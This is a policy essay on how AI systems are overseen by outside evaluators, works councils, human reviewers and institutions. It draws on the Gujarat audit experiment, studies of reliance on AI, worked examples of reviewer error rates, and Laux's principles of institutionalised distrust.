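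Lawmakers disagree with some experts about how much requiring audits by law would help. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, thinks strong legal requirements prevent companies from running tests just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they only want to comply, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. An experiment in India, where audits were already compulsory, suggests that how a law arranges audits matters as much as whether it requires them.

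### What happened when Gujarat changed its audits

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and followed them for two years. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers made four changes:

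- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but the share was 59% in the repeat measurements. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

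This evidence is unusually strong because plants were randomly assigned to the new system, and the researchers measured both the honesty of the reports and the pollution. It shows that compulsory audits can be nearly useless when the audited company controls the auditor's income, and that auditors can do much better under other rules. Because the changes were largely introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

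The lesson about money applies fairly well to AI. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and overlooked signs of fraud. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding, although it pays Accenture directly.

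But evaluators can depend on a company without taking its money. METR accepts no fee, but it needs access to unreleased models and gets free use of the companies' products. It has disclosed that both give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Bauer-Kahan has heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". A central fund wouldn't remove that worry unless the company also lost the power to turn an evaluator away, just as the plants in Gujarat couldn't pick a more agreeable auditor the following year.

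Repeat measurements would be harder to use in AI oversight. A second engineer can measure emissions from the same chimney, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model's behaviour counts as deception. AI companies could let a second team assess the same records, or hide known faults in the material to see whether evaluators find them. These checks would show how consistent and attentive the evaluators are, but not whether they are looking for the right dangers.

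Random assignment requires many auditors qualified to do the same job, but AI evaluators are few and specialised. A biology specialist, for example, can't take over an investigation of a model's training. The Gujarat auditors already knew how to measure pollution but often reported false readings, so better incentives quickly improved their reports. If AI evaluators are mostly honest but can't see enough of the evidence, changing who pays them will help less than giving them a legal right to see it.

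### Representatives of affected people

Evaluators mostly examine risks that they and the company consider important. The people an AI system monitors, scores or treats may care about something else, such as whether software records every pause in their work. Works councils and unions already give employees a say similar to the one Green wants for the public.

In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, to introduce technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The council can call in an expert when it has to assess an AI system. The employer pays for all of this but can't choose the council's members, and the law protects them from dismissal. Overseers can therefore take a company's money and remain independent if the company can't use payments or appointments as leverage.

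A works council's power over AI has limits. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The employer couldn't see how employees used those accounts, so the council's right over monitoring technology didn't apply. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives before they use high-risk AI at work, but this requirement doesn't give the representatives a right to refuse it.

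Representatives have sometimes changed how organisations can use AI. After a strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, won a contract under which studios can't require writers to use AI and must tell them when material they receive is AI-generated. In the Netherlands, civil rights groups and the trade union federation FNV joined a lawsuit against SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to flag people for possible welfare fraud. A court in The Hague ruled in 2020 that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and the government stopped using the system.

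Both groups could apply pressure, through a strike or a court order. Patients and community members on committees usually have less leverage. American research ethics committees must include at least one member with no other tie to the institution, but the professionals in the majority can easily outvote that person. There is little evidence that such members have changed a hospital's use of AI. A hospital could find out whether they have an effect by recording their objections and which ones led to a change.

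### Whether outside oversight can grow fast enough

A few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, according to Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom has campaigned for independent verification. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research will have six at OpenAI. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI company. Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners, he says. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

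A small team with free access could check a random selection of a company's incident reports, training records or safety claims, as long as the team chooses what to inspect and the company doesn't. Krell is probably right that six people can't review everything, but they don't have to, because a random audit needn't grow with the volume of output.

Some of the work does grow with AI use, because a serious incident needs its own investigation. Three people spending six days at OpenAI is at most 18 person-days on site. If each of the 80 incidents that California alleges took as much time, the visits would take 1,440 person-days, or about six and a half years of work for one person. Smaller incidents would take less time, but the analysis afterwards could take much more. A team of 20 or 30 investigators might manage it, which is few people for a large AI company but many for a nonprofit.

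A lack of money needn't hold back outside evaluation. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into the common fund, which they put at roughly $10 million to $50 million. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, at least four times as much. If Anthropic paid a quarter of that into a fund it didn't control, outside evaluators could hire many more people without depending on its goodwill for their salaries.

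Skilled people are harder to find. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway, and universities can't match the pay. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses the safety of critical systems, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Strict rules against such ties would shrink an already small field. Fewer qualified people would be excluded if the rules barred only those with shares in the company or a sales partnership with it, and required evaluators to disclose any other ties.

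Evaluators also have to keep up with faster development. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year ago, the models now change about twice as much during a three-month assessment. Developers could help by giving evaluators continuous access, so they don't have to start again with each model. Without it, evaluators may publish their assessment of a system after the company has replaced it.

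## Whether oversight roles lead people to trust AI to the right degree

Outside evaluators publish their findings partly to help other people decide how far to rely on an AI system. If this works, people's trust becomes calibrated, so they rely less on a system when it gets worse. Three groups make this judgment. Reviewers decide whether to accept individual outputs, organisations decide how much the AI may do unchecked, and the public decides whether to accept the whole arrangement. Something that raises one group's trust can mislead another. For example, a doctor's signature may reassure patients about an AI tool even if she no longer checks its results.

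*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) follows research on how people work with machines in distinguishing trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A tired reviewer may distrust the AI and still accept its answers because checking them would take all evening. Questionnaires about trust therefore can't replace a count of the answers people accept.

| Whose trust | What they rely on | How to measure it | A sign of calibration |
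|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's | Single outputs | Questionnaires, and how often she accepts right and wrong outputs | She accepts right outputs much more often than wrong ones |
| Organisation's | The AI working unchecked | The share of outputs it releases unchecked, and the error rate in an audit sample of them | It checks more when errors rise |
| Public's | The AI and its overseers together | Surveys, and whether people use the service or follow its advice | People trust a well-overseen system more than a badly overseen one |

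To measure how much a reviewer relies on AI, researchers can record her answer, show her the AI's, and see whether she changes her mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that this method can't measure reliance when her first answer already matches the AI's.

Researchers often study the public's trust in AI by asking people to imagine a situation. Schaffernak's two online experiments, with 489 and 570 members of the German public, tested how a doctor's use of AI affected people's trust in the decision and their intention to follow the advice. Participants imagined visits to a doctor who used different kinds of AI support, or none. Experiments like these can show what reassures people, but not whether their trust is justified.

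### A reviewer who adds errors

A reviewer can make an AI's decisions worse even if she catches some of its mistakes. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people accept wrong recommendations and override right ones, and that the two failures affect decisions differently.

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right. A reviewer accepts 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Whenever she rejects a wrong output she fixes it, and whenever she rejects a right one she replaces it with an error. (The numbers are invented.)

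| | AI is right (900) | AI is wrong (100) |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts | 855 correct decisions | 70 errors remain (over-reliance) |
| She rejects | 45 new errors (under-reliance) | 30 errors fixed |

With the reviewer there are 70 + 45 = 115 errors, compared with 100 if nobody had reviewed anything. She catches 30% of the AI's mistakes, but she has nine times as many chances to spoil a right output as to fix a wrong one. If *a* is the share of outputs that are right, *d* the share of wrong outputs she rejects and *f* the share of right outputs she rejects, she reduces errors only when

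(1 − *a*)*d* > *af*

For her review to leave fewer errors than this AI makes alone, the share of wrong outputs she rejects has to be more than nine times the share of right outputs she rejects. She could meet this condition by accepting 98% of the right outputs, which would leave 88 errors, or by rejecting half of the wrong ones, which would leave 95. Her employer could also have a second person check everything she rejects. If that person restored 20 of the 45 right outputs and none of the wrong ones, 95 errors would remain.

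This reviewer is worth having, even though she raises the number of errors, if accepting a wrong output does more than one and a half times as much harm as wrongly changing a correct one. A hospital could reasonably judge missed bleeds to be that much more harmful.

Her acceptance rate would not reveal the problem. She accepts 92.5% of outputs from an AI that is right 90% of the time, which looks almost perfectly calibrated. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two kinds of loss, one from following an AI too often or too rarely and the other from failing to tell good cases from bad. A reviewer who also rejected 75 outputs, but chose only incorrect ones, would leave 25 errors. By that standard, 25 of her 115 errors come from rejecting too few outputs and 90 from choosing poorly which ones to reject. Telling her to be more suspicious wouldn't help much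 unless she also got better at choosing which outputs to reject.

The task gets harder as the AI improves. If 99% of outputs were right and she behaved the same way, she would turn 10 errors into about 57. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. When people double-count evidence that they share with the AI, the AI does better alone once it is capable enough. If the overlap is heavy, this happens as soon as the AI is better than the person.

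### What helps reviewers tell right from wrong

Researchers have tried to calibrate reviewers' trust in AI by giving them more information, making them think harder and building up their skills. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) groups the methods this way and concludes that calibrating trust remains difficult despite some successes.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several displays on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Twenty people used each display, and the AI was right on six of every ten questions.

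| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Explanation written by an AI | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Puzzles | Probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT | Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| LSAT | Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| LSAT | Explanation written by an AI | 89.2% | 47.5% |

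On the LSAT, AI-written explanations helped people accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones. People who saw them were 72.5% accurate, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 60% for the AI alone. On the puzzles, people who saw such explanations corrected the AI's wrong answers least often, although the differences weren't statistically significant and the displays being compared used different AI models. The explanations likely helped more on the LSAT because readers can check a verbal argument against the question more easily than they can test a fluent description of a visual pattern.

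Even the best of these results might not be good enough for a more accurate AI. If people treated the answers of an AI that was right 90% of the time as the LSAT group treated theirs, they would leave about 150 errors in 1,000 outputs, compared with the AI's own 100. They might well reject fewer answers once they learned how accurate the AI was, but to improve on its accuracy they would have to become much more selective about which answers they rejected.

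Some displays make people more confident without making them more accurate. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people solved puzzles, saw the AI's answer and then saw an explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy stayed at about 49%.

Agreement between an AI's sources can mislead people in the same way. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants could also see what the AI concluded from each source alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, which meant agreement didn't make the AI more likely to be right. People still followed the AI more when they saw agreement, but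 seeing disagreement didn't change their decisions.

Other experiments have found gains, though not always of the kind an overseer needs:

- In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that pointed to specific evidence in a question increased appropriate switching between human and AI answers by 12%. The AI's stated confidence predicted switching only weakly.
- *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing the AI's confidence significantly improved people's performance, but asking them for feedback did not.
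- In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showing people the AI's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, there was no significant gain.

Making people stop and think can reduce over-reliance. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), forced pauses when people's trust was high made their reliance more appropriate and their decisions more accurate. When trust was low, showing an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds before the recommendation did not help. Perhaps it matters whether people spend the delay examining the advice or just waiting for it. Having an AI argue against the reviewer's choice is riskier. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), such a devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. In the example of 1,000 outputs, it would reduce errors overall only if the share of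 wrong outputs it helped reviewers catch were more than nine times the share of right outputs it led them to reject.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate 12 teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI's scores in front of them. The researchers had planted errors by secretly changing some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The raters knew that the AI could be wrong, but didn't know about the planted errors. If one planted error and one sound score were picked at random, the raters would report more agreement with the sound score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

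The AI's help reduced the raters' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points on scores the researchers hadn't altered. This may overstate the benefit, because the researcher who set the correct scores had also read the AI's comments. Raters could check the planted errors against the video, so real errors may be harder to spot. The experiment tested whether experts notice planted errors, not whether regular exposure to them makes experts more careful.

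The case for training and outcome feedback is not settled. Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of both training and confidence scores as inconsistent. In the embolism study, radiologists agreed with the AI more over time, but this may have been because they were learning or because they were checking less carefully. An organisation that introduces feedback should therefore test reviewers on both right and wrong outputs, before and after the change.

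### When good results earn lighter checks

Organisations often plan to reduce oversight as an AI proves reliable. An energy-industry practitioner quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. This is how people treat new employees, and it's sensible if the organisation measures performance properly and can restore oversight.

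A reviewer who misses errors can make an AI look more accurate than it is. In the example of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer fixes 30 of the AI's 100 errors. If her employer counts only confirmed corrections, the AI appears to be right 97% of the time, although the true figure is 90%. If she gets tired and fixes only 10, it appears to be right 99% of the time. Her employer would then reduce oversight because her reviewing had got worse. A random audit of the outputs she accepted would reveal the overestimate.

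Even with perfect checking, a clean record is weak evidence that rare failures won't happen. If an AI handles 3,000 cases without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. An organisation that can tolerate only one failure in 100,000 cases would need to see about 300,000 without one. Few organisations will wait that long, but they could instead test the AI on deliberately difficult cases. Those tests cover only dangers somebody has already thought of.

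The record also covers only past performance, so a new model version, a new scanner or a different group of patients can immediately make it irrelevant. Permission to run with fewer checks should therefore lapse when the model or its work changes, and the organisation should keep making some random checks to catch changes nobody announced.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%. A manager who looked only at accuracy would probably have given them the same oversight.

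Managers also have a reason to interpret the evidence favorably. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that general-purpose AI can deliver the promised automation only as far as people relax their oversight. As with escalation thresholds, the people who have to make the savings shouldn't decide how far to relax it.

Some decisions may need human approval no matter how well the AI has performed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a person approve each decision above a set value or about vulnerable people, with lighter monitoring of other decisions.

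### Does a human in the loop reassure people?

The public can't inspect audit samples, so it has to judge AI by simpler signs. One of the most obvious is a human overseer. In an online experiment published in 2021, Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo found that people initially trusted an AI system more if they were told humans were still involved in its decisions. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, describes a growing number of studies in which people felt more comfortable with AI when a human took part. They may think the human will prevent errors, understand their circumstances, explain the decision or take the blame.

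The article describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same AI tool, DocBot, to plan treatment. AutoMedica lets it work alone, while doctors at BetterTogether review its plans. If DocBot is right 90% of the time and the doctors behave like the reviewer in the table, BetterTogether would make 115 errors per 1,000 patients and AutoMedica would make 100. Many patients would probably still choose BetterTogether. Some might have good reasons, such as wanting a doctor to talk to, but anyone who chose it for safety would be making a mistake.

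Telling people that a human is in the loop raises their trust, but if the human is ineffective, they are relying on protection they don't have. Laux called this misplaced trust in an Oxford Internet Institute podcast. *Humanwashing* (2026) complains that claims of automatic protection from a human in the loop are now so common online that they dominate AI-generated search summaries on the subject.

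Showing that the public's trust is calibrated would require evidence that it also falls when oversight is poor. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment described in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), in which people trusted an adviser less when errors were present. The errors accounted for about 12% of the variation in general trust and 15% of the variation in willingness to use the adviser again. People can therefore withdraw their trust in response to bad work. But a patient rarely sees what a reviewer has missed, so bad oversight may not reduce trust in a hospital until something goes badly wrong.

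This evidence is about people who give advice or take part in decisions. It may not apply to boards and certificates, because a patient can ask a doctor to explain a diagnosis but can't put questions to a certificate. The data scientist Bran Knowles, quoted in *Research explores promoting public trust in AI* (2021), argues that the public can't judge individual AI systems and shouldn't have to. According to Knowles, people only need to know that someone with the right skills is examining AI and can impose sanctions if it causes harm or is likely to.

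Researchers could test whether people's trust matches how well a safeguard works by describing the same AI to several groups, each with a different safeguard: a doctor, an expert panel, an ethics board or a certificate. Half of each group would learn that the safeguard catches 80% of errors, and half that it catches 10%. If both halves trusted the AI equally, their trust would depend on there being a safeguard, regardless of how well it works. If the people told 10% trusted the AI much less, publishing the catch rate would help people trust AI to the right degree.

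### Laux's case for institutions built on distrust

Laux thinks the way to earn well-placed trust is to design oversight on the assumption that the overseers might fail. He borrows the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies produce trust by institutionalising distrust. Elections, courts and the separation of powers protect citizens in case officials are incompetent or corrupt, so citizens can take the risk of trusting them.

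Human overseers of AI have the same two weaknesses. They may lack competence, or they may have bad incentives, such as an auditor's wish to be hired again. Laux turns Sztompka's list of democratic safeguards into six principles, meant mainly for public institutions:

| Principle | What it asks for | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Written reasons for using the AI, and evidence that its overseers can do their job | Reports can suggest certainty about contested values such as fairness |
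| Periodical mandates | Rotating auditors, so they depend less on pleasing one client | New auditors have less experience of the system |
| Collective decisions | Several people deciding together, so one corrupt member matters less | Groups can polarise or amplify their members' mistakes |
| Limited powers | Oversight bodies that check each other, with none in sole control | Power may move from a capable body to a less capable one |
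| Accountability | Appeals, complaints and lawsuits | People need to know how the oversight failed |
| Transparency | Publishing how oversight works, how well it performs and whether the overseers use AI themselves | The information must make sense to laypeople |

An auditor who has studied one hospital's AI for five years knows where its faults tend to appear, but may also have grown close to the managers who pay her. Rotating in a replacement brings more independence, but the newcomer is more likely to miss something. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence. A hospital could also stagger the changes so that a newcomer works alongside someone who knows the system.

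Laux expects every applicable principle to help with bad incentives. He is much less sure that the principles will make overseers more competent, and thinks rotation could make them less so. This is a serious limit, because the reviewer in the table can add 15 errors without any bad motive. Appeals and published reports might expose her mistakes, but they wouldn't teach her to recognise a wrong output.

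A harder objection is that these safeguards could themselves make oversight look more effective than it is. An agency could publish a long justification, rotate its auditors, set up an appeals office and still miss most of the AI's errors. People would see more oversight and trust the AI more, without having better reason to. Laux partly anticipates this objection by distinguishing between being trustworthy and being trusted, and says that oversight that demonstrably doesn't work isn't trustworthy. He also wants technical standards to require organisations to disclose how well their overseers perform.

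That requirement is the strongest response to the objection. In the podcast, Laux imagines a company that gives an overseer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, then ticks a box saying it has instructed her. He says someone would have to test her afterwards to find out whether the instructions work. If the company then published that she caught 30% of planted errors and rejected 5% of correct outputs, people would have evidence on which to base their trust. Organisations with poor results would have strong reasons to resist, and Laux accepts that such tests are slow and expensive.

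The evidence that distrust improves overseers is stronger than the evidence that it improves the public's judgment of them. The reformed audits in Gujarat made auditors more honest, which supports Laux's claim that distrust improves overseers, at least for incentives. But the experiment didn't test whether people living near the industrial plants came to trust the right ones. Publishing a catch rate could also fail if nobody reads it or if people remember only that a human was involved.

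Reliable oversight does not oblige everyone to trust the result. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a health insurer that uses AI to predict customers' illnesses and raise their premiums. Even if independent agencies have certified that the AI meets every requirement, the insurer still profits if the AI overestimates the risk. A customer could believe the certificate and still have good reason to distrust how the insurer uses the predictions.
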